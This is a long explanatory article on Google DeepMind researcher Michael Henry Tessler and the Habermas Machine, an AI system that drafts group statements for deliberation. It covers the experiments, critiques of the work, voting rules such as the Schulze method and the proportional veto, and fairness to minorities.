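# Michael Henry Tessler on AI for collective decisions and plural human values

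## Who Tessler is and the problem he wants AI to help solve

Michael Henry Tessler, who goes by MH, is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. He co-led the work on the Habermas Machine, a system of large language models that takes the written opinions of a small, divided group and drafts a statement its members can endorse. The team named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Deliberation involves more than voting or answering a poll, because people give their reasons, hear other people's, and may change their minds. It is slow, expensive and hard to do with more than a few people at once, and Tessler wants to know whether AI could change that.

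He came to the question from the psychology of language. He studied mathematics at the University of Virginia and cognitive neuroscience at the US National Institutes of Health before his PhD in psychology at Stanford, according to the Burnes Center for Social Change's event page *The Peacemaking Machine*. His homepage lists a 2018 dissertation on how people communicate generalisations, then a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT with the cognitive scientists Josh Tenenbaum and Roger Levy. Most of his papers from those years are about how listeners work out what speakers mean, such as what "warm" means in winter or how polite people balance being kind against being informative. He now lists "how AI can learn human values from language" among his interests. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *MH Tessler*, he works on the safety of language models and on their alignment,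 the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and is deeply interested in using these models to support human deliberation and extend it to more people.

### What he has said, and with whom

Almost everything Tessler has published on AI and democracy has co-authors, so it matters who said what.

The central paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, appeared in *Science* on 18 October 2024. It reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, who preferred AI-written statements to those of human mediators somewhat more often than not. Of its twelve authors, Tessler and Michiel Bakker, who works at both DeepMind and MIT, contributed equally.

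The best source for Tessler's own words is an *MIT Technology Review* article published when the paper came out, *AI could help people find common ground during deliberations*. Tessler told the magazine that the model had learned to pick out overlap between group members' ideas, and that it was "not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator". He had reason to care about the distinction, having co-authored a paper with nineteen others earlier that year on reducing the harms of persuasive AI. He also said the model could not check facts, keep people on topic, or moderate a discussion.

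Tessler and his eleven co-authors write in their joint paper that the training aims to maximise the group's approval of the statement. A statement can win approval because it reflects real overlap between people's views, but also because it is agreeably worded, a possibility Tessler leaves out of his own description of the training.

On 27 February 2025 Tessler and Bakker spoke together at Northeastern University in Boston. The organisers filmed the event, which is in the lecture archive Reboot Democracy's *Rebooting Democracy in the Age of AI*. A written report by one of the hosts, The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), paraphrases two answers that Tessler gave by himself:

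- Costas Panagopoulos, a political scientist at Northeastern, asked how AI-mediated deliberation compares with older methods at changing attitudes on polarised topics such as Brexit. Tessler replied that opinions had shifted by a small but significant amount, and that deeply entrenched issues had stayed largely where they were.
- Jose L. Marti of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona asked whether the system helps people reason their way to agreement or only polishes common ground they already had. Tessler accepted that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and loses the emotional cues and personal bonds of a face-to-face meeting. He saw potential in hybrids that combine AI with traditional discussion.

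Only the two words in quotation marks are verbatim; the rest is the host's summary, published three weeks later. The report's opening quotation, about meaningful deliberation becoming harder, is Bakker's. The report attributes its warnings about algorithmic bias to both speakers jointly.

Tessler and Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford psychologist and co-author of the *Science* paper, were next scheduled to speak at a seminar on the Habermas Machine in Oxford on 3 June 2025. The university's listing, OxTalks' *Michael Henry Tessler*, gives the title and speakers but no summary of the talk, so it doesn't show what they said or confirm that the seminar took place. Summerfield had also discussed the research alone in an interview of 25 October 2024, The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground* (2024). The interview sometimes provides the most convenient explanation of the project,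 though in Summerfield's words rather than Tessler's.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest political argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published the eleven-author essay in August 2025. Tessler and Georgina Evans of DeepMind contributed equally, and six of the eleven had also co-written the *Science* paper. The group presented the essay at a Knight Institute workshop in April 2025 and released it as a preprint in January 2026 (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026).

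Tessler also co-wrote several related papers. His dblp bibliography, *Michael Henry Tessler*, includes a 2022 paper, with Bakker as first author, on fine-tuning language models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences. The system in that paper was the forerunner of the Habermas Machine. The bibliography also includes *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), with 27 authors, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), with 33. Both author lists are mostly alphabetical, and being one of so many authors is weak evidence of what any one person would defend in detail.

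That leaves little that is Tessler's alone: a few quoted sentences, two paraphrased answers and a line on a website. He is noticeably more cautious in these than in the joint work. The *Science* paper concludes that its approach is "time-efficient, fair, scalable", while Tessler on his own talks mostly about what the system lacks. I would not read a private disagreement into this, since reporters and audiences tend to ask about limits.

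Some of Tessler's colleagues call this line of work pluralistic alignment, which means making AI systems responsive to people whose values differ, instead of to one averaged set of preferences. In a June 2025 talk abstract, Kellogg School of Management's *The Habermas Machine* (2025), Bakker presents AI-mediated deliberation as informing "broader efforts in pluralistic AI alignment". Tessler does not use the term in the interview, in the reported answers, on his homepage or in the Knight essay he co-wrote, but he has co-authored at least one paper that uses a version of it. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), which lists him fourth of nine authors, refers to "pluralistic model alignment" and credits earlier work by Taylor Sorensen.

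The paper shows what the term means in practice. Developers usually train a model towards one correct label and treat disagreement between the people who supply the labels as noise. Sorensen and colleagues tried to model the disagreement instead. One language model used a person's past ratings to write a "value profile", a plain-language description of what that person seems to care about, and a second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. On the four large datasets, the best profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in the original ratings. They also predicted people's answers better than demographic data did in four of the five datasets that included such data. A smaller dataset came from the Habermas Machine experiments, which are relevant because the machine also has to predict what each individual will agree with.

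### Why public deliberation is hard to scale

Tessler and colleagues open the Knight essay with the reform of kidney allocation in the United States, drawing on David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022). In the early 2000s, concern grew over the existing system, which took account of how long patients had waited for a transplant and how many more years they could expect to live. Critics asked whether it discriminated against older people, whether it recognised medical urgency, and whether it treated demographic groups fairly. Public consultations invited everyone affected to take part, and after many rounds of feedback they led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the change. Tessler and colleagues see only one serious limitation, which is that the process took 20 years.

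It is a good example of deliberation that worked, but a weaker example of a problem AI could fix. The paper does not break down how the 20 years were spent. The Habermas Machine writes in seconds a statement that takes a human mediator several minutes, but that saves much time only if drafting was the bottleneck. Data analysis, institutional approval and political resistance could each delay a policy for years, and a faster mediator would not obviously help with any of them.

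The authors also see drawbacks in quicker ways of consulting the public. Focus groups give detailed answers, but they are too small to represent a population, and group dynamics can bias them. Door-to-door canvassing reaches more people but takes a lot of time and money. Polls can show the balance of opinion on a few questions, but respondents don't discuss the issues with each other, and the wording of a question can sway the result. Online platforms such as Pol.is and Remesh let large numbers of people submit short statements and vote on each other's, then use machine learning to map where they agree. The authors think these tools scale well but miss much of the reasoning behind people's views.

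A citizens' assembly is the most thorough of the existing options. Organisers pick a small group of citizens by lot, so that it resembles the wider population, and the group deliberates on a public question. Tessler and colleagues note in the *Science* paper that France, Canada and Iceland have all used large assemblies for important national decisions. They also list the drawbacks. Assemblies require a great deal of time and money from organisers and participants, and only a limited number of people can deliberate at once. Some members are heard more than others, some may take up extreme positions to gain influence, and loyalty to a group can harden opinions. Studies of the results conflict, suggesting that assemblies can make opinions more alike or more polarised, and decisions better or worse.

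The Knight essay organises these trade-offs using the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative trilemma. Fishkin claims that three democratic goals are hard to achieve together: political equality, where everyone's voice counts the same; mass participation, where as many people as possible take part; and deliberation, where people think the issues through. Existing institutions tend to achieve two of them.

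| Goals achieved | Example | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and participation | Large-scale voting | Deliberation: people can vote without discussing or considering the issue |
| Participation and deliberation | Online discussion forums | Equality: access is uneven and organised interests can dominate |
| Equality and deliberation | Stanford's Deliberative Polls, in which a representative sample gets balanced information and discusses it in structured groups | Participation: the format is difficult to extend to large numbers |

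The trilemma describes a tension between Fishkin's three goals, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. A forum with good moderation may be less unequal than one without it, and a country could hold more deliberative polls if it paid for them. AI mediation could therefore be useful without removing the trade-off, by making a given amount of equality and deliberation cheaper to provide. Tessler and colleagues are most hopeful about participation, since software could in principle handle far more opinions than a human mediator. But their experiments used groups of about five, so mass deliberation remains a proposal.

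### Common ground and caucus mediation

The Habermas Machine looks for common ground, which the Knight essay defines as the propositions that participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they hold them as deep personal beliefs. The concept comes from linguistics, where Robert Stalnaker used it in the 1970s to explain what speakers take for granted. Before joining DeepMind, Tessler published a 2019 paper with Manuel Bohn and Michael Frank on how common ground helps people learn words.

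Two people who disagree about immigration might both accept, for the sake of a discussion, that the asylum system is too slow, without giving up any convictions. Common ground can also include an agreed account of a dispute, such as "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a later meeting or a vote. Participants might even dislike an outcome but accept it as legitimate because the process was fair. Common ground is therefore much easier to reach than consensus, and high support for a group statement does not by itself show that anybody changed their mind.

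To find it, the team borrowed caucus mediation from human mediators. In this method, the mediator deals with each participant privately and then makes a proposal meant to be acceptable to all of them. In the AI-mediated deliberations of the *Science* experiments, participants sent their opinions to the machine rather than to one another, and received a group statement in return.

The Knight essay argues that this has real advantages. People may be more honest when they don't have to worry about what the others will think, and nobody can dominate the discussion because participants don't talk to each other. The drawback is that they have little chance to build trust or empathy. The essay calls it an open empirical question whether a good proposal needs trust and empathy, and whether people will stand by an agreement they reached without them. It says the answer probably depends on the setting.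 Trust may be a priority in resolving a conflict, whereas a political or business negotiation may mainly need a text that everyone can sign.

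## Finding common ground in a small group

In the *Science* experiments, groups of about five people spent roughly an hour discussing three questions about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. To produce the questions, the researchers wrote 175 examples, used a language model to generate 10,000 questions from them, and kept about 5,500 after checking for safety, clarity and the potential to start a discussion.

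### One round, step by step

Each question took about 15 minutes. Tessler and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Each participant spends five minutes writing a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65 words, and people typically gave a reason as well as a position.
2. A generative model, the part of the system that writes, uses all the opinions to draft 16 candidate statements.
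3. A personalised reward model predicts how much each participant would agree with each candidate, based on what that person wrote. This gives every member of the group a predicted ranking of the 16.
4. The system treats these rankings as ballots in a simulated election, which it counts with a ranked-voting rule called the Schulze method. It repeats the process so that it has several winners to show the group.
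5. Participants rate and rank those statements themselves, and a real election under the same rule picks one.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to produce revised statements in the same way.
7. Participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best revised statement and the best initial one.

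Participants also rated their position on each issue before the first round and after the last, which let the researchers see whether anyone's view had changed.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The generative model has 70 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it on statements that earlier groups had rated highly. The reward model is much smaller, at 1.4 billion parameters, and learned from earlier participants' rankings, which the researchers broke down into pairs: this person preferred statement *a* to statement *b*. It gives each statement a score *r* for each person, and a standard formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns the scores into a probability:

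P(the person prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplementary materials, the small model predicted people's rankings significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model that the researchers had prompted but not trained for the task. Both models are now old, so the experiments are a better guide to the procedure than to how well current AI could write the statements.

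The same explainer describes a session on compulsory voting. The winning first statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsion but was mainly against it, and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. The critiques changed only minor details. Four of the five participants ended up opposed to fining people who don't vote, while the fifth, who had stopped taking part by the critique stage, still disagreed. The session is not quite typical, because the researchers were using it to compare versions of the system, but it shows that the machine can add a new idea as well as summarise.

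### How it compares with human mediators

To test whether people could do the same job, the researchers recruited 75 six-person groups, 439 people in all, and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and offered them bonuses of up to about half their base pay for statements the group preferred. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine.

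They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them as better argued. This is a real advantage but not a large one, and several features of the test limit what it can tell us:

- The mediators were ordinary participants with some training. A professional might have done better.
- There was no critique round, so the test compared first drafts only. A human mediator would normally be able to ask questions and try again.
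- The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words on average against 105. People tended to like longer statements, though the machine's lead in endorsement survived when the researchers controlled for length.

155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical. They were also less likely to think that a machine-written statement reflected its writer's own opinion, which gives some support to the word "unbiased" in the paper's abstract. But their ratings of how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions did not differ significantly.

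People may like a statement more when they think a neutral machine wrote it, according to Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology. He raises this concern in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, an early critique of the *Science* paper. Participants in the main experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. The concern probably matters less for the comparison with human mediators, where DeepMind did not explicitly tell participants this, according to *AI could help people find common ground during deliberations*. The consent form mentioned only that algorithms would be involved. That makes the comparison cleaner, but it also meant being less open with participants.

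### Whether the critiques help

The next experiments had no human mediators and brought back the critique round. In three cohorts, totalling 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time.

An alternative explanation is that people favoured the second statement to justify the effort they had just put into criticising the first, whatever the second contained. To test this, Tessler and colleagues ran a control experiment with 245 new participants in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the statements they then ranked came from a version of the machine that had not received the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't, even after the researchers controlled for length.

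This is some of the strongest evidence in the paper. Since everyone had made the same effort, the difference must come from what people wrote. It shows that the group liked the revised statements more, not that the statements were wiser or better informed. The experiments stopped after one round of critiques, so they don't show what more rounds could achieve.

### Do people change their minds?

To measure changes of position, the researchers used a group agreement index, which is the gap between the percentage of members who agree with a position, such as "Taxes are too high", and the percentage who disagree. If 80% agree and 20% disagree, the index is 60. In a group of five it works like this:

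| Agree or disagree | Neutral | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 against 0 | 1 | 80 |
| 4 against 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 against 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 3 against 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 against 2 | 1 | 0 |

The index depends only on which side people are on. Moving from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" doesn't change it, but one person crossing from a minority of two to a majority of three raises it by 40 points.

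After AI mediation, the index rose by about eight points on average, with increases of 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three cohorts. That is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people, in 75 groups, read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their index fell by half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that mediation does more to reduce division than exposure to other people's views alone. The result supports that, but these participants could not reply to each other, so the experiment does not compare the machine with a conversation. They also had no critique round, so they differed from the main groups in more than one way.

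The effect may not depend on AI either. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged about as much in the rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the caucus process may be responsible. If so, AI mainly makes the process faster and cheaper, which is roughly how the paper presents it.

Participants' own reports fit a modest effect. In 60.3% of rounds they reported no change of view, and in 30.1% they said they had moved closer to the group's opinion. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Many people therefore preferred the group's wording without feeling that they had changed their minds, as one would expect if the machine mostly finds common ground.

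Tessler was similarly modest at Northeastern. His remark that entrenched issues had hardly moved is based on results from the virtual citizens' assembly, where support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75% but views on Brexit did not change. The method is still useful, but it may be least effective on the divisions that people most want to heal.

Tessler accurately describes the training when he says the model "was not trained to be persuasive." The reward model learned to predict how much people would agree with a statement, and nobody rewarded the system for changing anyone's position. But a system can persuade without being trained to. A text written to win the approval of people who disagree will tend to put each side's case in terms the other can accept, which is a fairly good way to change minds. Tessler's claim rules out that the developers meant the model to persuade,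 but whether it does persuade people has to be checked separately.

This matters more because, as Tessler acknowledged, the machine can't check facts. The joint paper acknowledges that if participants' opinions are ill-informed, the machine's statement may be too. Five people who share a false belief could get a clear, well-written statement of it and endorse it enthusiastically. Tessler and his co-authors reply that other democratic processes have the same weakness, and that the machine should be one part of a larger process. Citizens' assemblies, for example, usually hear from experts first.

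### Aggregation or deliberation?

In a question at Northeastern, José Luis Martí raised an objection that several critics have made in print. They argue that the machine collects opinions and computes an acceptable text, and that this shouldn't be called deliberation.

Palomo Hernández gives the most detailed version in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025). He counts only four times that participants do anything, two to write and two to evaluate, and they are alone each time. (The final choice between the two winning statements is a fifth.) They never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. He argues that deliberative democracy should give people a space to work out what their preferences ought to be, whereas the machine takes preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them.

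He also thinks the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. In Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas wants people to enter a discussion open to agreement but does not require them to reach it, and in 2022 even described consensus as "unattainable". The machine, by contrast, has failed if it doesn't produce an agreement. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is friendlier to using AI in deliberation but has related doubts about the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

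Writing on BLOG@CACM, Sætra puts more weight on relationships. He argues that much of the valuable work of democracy happens through friction between people, because disagreement and emotion reveal their underlying values. He points out that the *Science* study did not measure whether participants came to trust, respect or empathise with one another, and worries about a "consensus machine" that finds acceptable wording but leaves the tensions unresolved.

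Some of this criticism goes too far. The machine does more than add up fixed preferences, since opinions shifted and critiques improved the statements. In the compulsory voting session, it produced a compromise that no count of the original opinions could have found. The charge that it demands agreement is also too strong, since a group statement can describe a disagreement. Still, the ballot always produces a winner. Participants can give every statement a low rating, but they can't vote to end without a winner.

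The criticism about reasons is harder to answer. Participants do exchange reasons in a sense, since they give their own and respond to a statement that may contain other people's. But the machine selects which reasons to include and how to phrase them, and participants can't ask each other what they meant or notice that an argument has been left out. Joongi Shin, a researcher at Aalto University, raises a related practical concern in *AI could help people find common ground during deliberations*, saying that such systems could cause ethical problems unless people can see the inputs as well as the summaries. Showing participants the original opinions alongside the statement would be easy, but it would give up some of the privacy that makes caucus mediation attractive.

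We also can't tell from the experiments why people changed their views. They may have been persuaded by a good argument or drifted towards a text because it was labelled as the group's opinion. The participants who read each other's opinions didn't converge, which counts against simple conformity, but five separate opinions put less pressure on a person than one collective statement.

Tessler did not really contest the objection. His description of the approach in The GovLab's report, "minimally deliberative", seems right. It is also much weaker than the *Science* paper's claim to be the first demonstration that AI can "mediate human collective deliberation at scale".

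### Putting AI before a live discussion

A hybrid of the kind Tessler mentioned could use AI to prepare people for a conversation they then have with each other. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,173 people in the United States. Bakker, but not Tessler, is a co-author.

Participants read a short briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or police use of live facial recognition. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot that asked about their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the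 policy by live text chat in 391 groups of three.

The researchers scored the chats with the Discourse Quality Index, which covers criteria including how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31, where d is the difference in standard deviations) and those that had reflected in writing (d = 0.27). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members had opposing views. In other groups, scores were similar across the three conditions.

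The chatbot led people to change their minds earlier, but not more. Before the discussion began, 30.1% of chatbot users had shifted their answer, against 17.4% of those who watched the video. Between the start and the end, the average participant moved by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale after using the chatbot, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video. Li and colleagues take these similar totals as a sign that the chatbot wasn't steering people. That is reassuring, but people could have moved by similar amounts for different reasons.

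The trial also measured some of what Sætra found missing from the *Science* study. Before the discussion, chatbot users reported slightly more empathy for opponents and a slightly better understanding of their reasons than people who had reflected in writing. Afterward, only the difference in empathy remained. The discussion seems to have given the other participants much of the same benefit.

Discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme members of a group in all three conditions, including the one with no reflection. This casts some doubt on reading the *Science* paper as evidence that people need a mediator to converge. Reading strangers' opinions did not bring people closer together in that paper, but conversation did in this study. The two studies used different measures, topics and countries, so the contrast is only suggestive. A direct test would give some groups the Habermas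 Machine, some a live discussion and some both.

The headline result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the same AI model, Gemma 4, served as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured a style of argument that it had encouraged. However, Li and colleagues checked the scores against a second model and, for a sample of 108 messages, against human judgement, and found them reliable. Second, everyone in a group had the same preparation, which would rarely happen outside an experiment.

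Other researchers have put AI into the discussion. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a trained AI facilitator matched the study's expert benchmark on whether people felt heard, how productive the group was and how well the group did its tasks, while intervening less. But part of the evidence comes from comparing two separate studies, which is weaker than random assignment. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) had groups divide money between charities in discussions of at most five minutes. It compared AI facilitators only with one another and with no facilitator, so it can't show whether AI facilitates better or worse than a person.

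## Representing conflicting views fairly

A statement that most of a group likes can still be unfair to the rest. The Habermas Machine's approach to this problem is its main link to alignment research, because the usual method of training a language model on human preferences has no step for handling disagreement. Developers pool comparisons from many people and use them to train a single reward model, which scores the language model's answers.

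Suppose 60% of people prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, and 40% prefer *b*. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's best-fitting scores put *a* ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The scores would be the same if every person leaned slightly towards *a*, choosing it 60% of the time. In both cases, a language model that learns to maximise the reward will tend to give everybody answer *a*.

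The Habermas Machine predicts a separate score for each participant and only then combines the predictions, using a rule that its designers chose openly and could change. This is a narrow form of pluralistic alignment, since the system accounts for about five people at a time on one question and has no effect on how a model treats anyone else.

### The 2022 forerunner

The design goes back to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), which Tessler co-wrote. As in the later machine, a language model drafted 16 statements from the opinions of four or five people, and a reward model predicted how much each of them would agree with each draft. The difference was in the last step, where the system picked a winner using a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual scores into one score for the group.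 Bakker and colleagues compared three:

- The utilitarian function takes the average score.
- The Rawlsian or egalitarian function takes the lowest score, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging social arrangements by how they treat the worst off.
- The Bernoulli-Nash function multiplies the scores together. It falls between the other two, because one very low score drags down the product.

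Participants rated the statements that each function had selected. If the functions worked as intended, the utilitarian choice should have had the highest average rating, the Rawlsian choice the highest minimum, and so on. None of them showed the expected advantage. The only difference that was clearly more than chance was the opposite of what was expected, with the utilitarian choice leaving the least satisfied member happier than the Rawlsian choice did.

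Bakker and colleagues think this is partly because utilitarian selection already helped the least satisfied members, so the functions had similar results. Prediction errors may also have contributed, because a rule that uses only the lowest of five predictions will often rely on a mistaken one.

Predicting individual agreement seemed to help. On questions where at least one member dissented, the utilitarian version produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% for the same generator without the reward model. So the paper is decent evidence for modelling people separately, but it doesn't show that developers can make the outcome fairer by changing the formula.

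### Three places where unfairness can enter

The Knight essay looks for unfairness in each part of the machine: the drafts it generates, the rankings it predicts, and the way it counts those rankings. It calls for designers to build fairness into all three and keep checking the results.

People can vote only for the drafts they are offered, so if all 16 are variations on the majority's view, even a perfect count won't help those who disagree. The system in the *Science* experiments had no mechanism for varying the drafts beyond preventing exact repeats. The essay proposes a set of drafts that together reflect the range of opinion in proportion, while individual drafts lean towards one side or try an unexpected compromise.

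Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that voting on finished drafts leaves too much to the model, which has already decided what trade-offs to offer. They build fairness into the writing. Each participant has a stand-in, such as a language model prompted with that person's opinion. As the statement grows, the stand-in estimates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is from that person's point of view. The person's utility for the whole statement is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

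U_i = β × [log π_i(token 1) + log π_i(token 2) + …]

Here π_i is the probability that person *i*'s stand-in assigns to each token, given the text so far, and β is a scaling factor. The system searches possible continuations for a statement that makes the lowest U_i as high as possible, following the same Rawlsian rule. Blair and Larson report that this served the worst-off participant better than the Habermas Machine did. However, their method assumes that people will accept text to which their stand-in assigns high probability, and a person may reject what a statement says even if it sounds like something they would write.

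Predicted rankings can be unfair in a less visible way. If the reward model predicts someone's ranking wrongly, the simulated election counts a vote that person would not have cast. The essay compares this to voters struggling with a confusing ballot. Its main concern is for people who write non-standard English or are more at home in another language, people who find it hard to put their views into words, and groups that were rare in the training data. The *Science* team trained the machine on data from 2,110 people in the UK, with over-65s under-represented. The machine performed equally well with a demographically representative sample. But a good average can hide poor predictions for a small group, and the essay says that targeted tests are still necessary.

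In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) fine-tuned language models on the policy choices of volunteers during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's other choices more accurately, on average, than a rule that assumed everyone backs whatever their side's candidate proposes. But higher average accuracy doesn't mean the models were equally accurate for everyone, which is what the essay says fairness requires.

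One remedy the essay suggests is for the system to take account of how unsure it is about each person, instead of treating its best guess as a vote. The system could also ask people to clarify their views when it is uncertain, or show them their predicted rankings and let them make corrections. The existing machine has a partial safeguard, because participants rank the shortlist themselves and can criticise the winner. These steps can't restore a draft that the simulated election eliminated, though a critique might lead to a similar one. A written critique also relies on the writing skills of the people whose writing the model may have misread.

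The remaining part is counting the votes. The essay sees an explicit voting rule as an advantage because designers can adjust it to suit different ideas of fairness, for example by giving a minority more influence. But reasonable rules can give very different results.

### What the voting rule costs a minority

Suppose five people rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

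| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 26 | 4 |

The utilitarian rule picks C, which has the highest total score. The Rawlsian rule picks B, which has the highest minimum score. Pairwise majority voting, in which the group votes on the statements two at a time, picks A, which beats both B and C by three to two. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, always picks the statement that beats every other one in pairwise votes, if there is one.

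If Person 1 lies and rates C at 1 instead of 4, C's total falls to 23 and the utilitarian rule switches from C to B, which Person 1 prefers. The lie doesn't change the result of pairwise voting, because Person 1 still ranks A first, B second and C third.

The essay gives two reasons for preferring rankings to welfare functions. The first is that rankings remove the reward for exaggerating, though people can still gain by misreporting their order of preference. The second is that adding up scores relies on the questionable assumption that one person's 6 means the same as another's.

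The drawback is that counting leaves out how strongly people feel. Two of the five strongly disagree with A, and a statement that everyone somewhat agrees with was available, so A is an odd choice for a system meant to find common ground.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the Habermas Machine in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They call the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian" and want a guarantee for minorities that holds in every group. They propose the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A bloc of voters that makes up a share *p* of the group can veto a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than 1 − *p* of the pool.

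In the example, Persons 4 and 5 are 40% of the group, so to veto a statement they must both prefer more than 60% of the pool to it. They both prefer B and C, which are 67% of the pool, to A, so they can veto A. The other three people need more than 40%, and they can veto C because they all prefer A and B to it. Nobody can veto B, so it is the only statement left.

Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on simulated data, using ChatGPT to write both the statements and the preferences of imaginary people. The Schulze method could pick statements that failed the veto test by a wide margin. Language models that wrote their own common-ground statements did well unless they were poorly tuned to the population. The results show that the Schulze method can fail, but not how often it would fail for real groups.

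The veto has its own weakness because it depends heavily on which statements are in the pool. Here, adding a near copy of A that everyone likes slightly less than A changes the result from B to A. Persons 4 and 5 now prefer only two of the four statements, or 50%, to A, so they lose their veto. The other three prefer A and its copy to B, which is also 50% but is enough for them to veto B.

The Schulze method avoids this because it is clone-proof, meaning that exact copies of a candidate don't affect the result. This helps when a language model writes 16 drafts that may be much alike, and Chooi and colleagues say this is why the *Science* team chose the method. They respond with an example in which 99 neutral drafts compete with one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting draft, it wins under Schulze, whereas the veto lets a small minority block it. They accept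 that the veto is fair only if the pool is broadly acceptable to the voters, so their method of choosing a winner still depends on the drafts being generated fairly.

The method in *Generative Social Choice* (2025) produces a set of statements instead of a single winner. Each statement represents a different part of the group, and the statements may conflict. In the example, A could represent the first three people and C the other two, so everyone would have a statement they rate at 6 or 7. The set would represent the group more accurately than any one statement, but it is less useful to people who have to agree on one text.

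### Whether minorities were heard

The *Science* experiments provide some evidence of how minorities fared in practice. For each question, the researchers divided the group into a majority and a minority by whether people had initially agreed or disagreed with the position. They converted the opinions and the winning statement into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used regression to estimate which mixture of the opinions best matched the statement.

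After the opinion stage, each side's influence was roughly proportional to its size. In a group split four to one, the lone dissenter would have about a fifth of the influence. After the critiques, minorities had more influence than their share of the group, possibly because people who already like a statement have less to say about it, so the most substantial critiques come from people whose views it represented poorly.

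This is encouraging, and it answers the simplest worry, that the machine just writes down what most people think. But similarity in meaning is an imperfect measure of fair treatment, because a statement could discuss the minority's argument at length and then reject it. The Knight essay points out that good common ground often includes new ideas and framings, which a mixture of the original opinions can't capture. As Chooi and colleagues note, the finding is also an average, so it doesn't guarantee fair treatment for the minority in any particular group. "Minority" here means only the smaller side on one question, so the result doesn't show whether the machine serves ethnic or linguistic minorities well.

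*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on using AI to scale up deliberation, notes that support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones. That need not be unfair, because the majority may have had better arguments. The *Science* team also checked whether bias in the statements explained how people's views changed, and found no statistical relationship. Still, a minority can influence the wording of a statement while losing support for its position. According to The GovLab, Tessler and Bakker acknowledged at Northeastern that such a system could favour majority opinions and subtly marginalise the rest.

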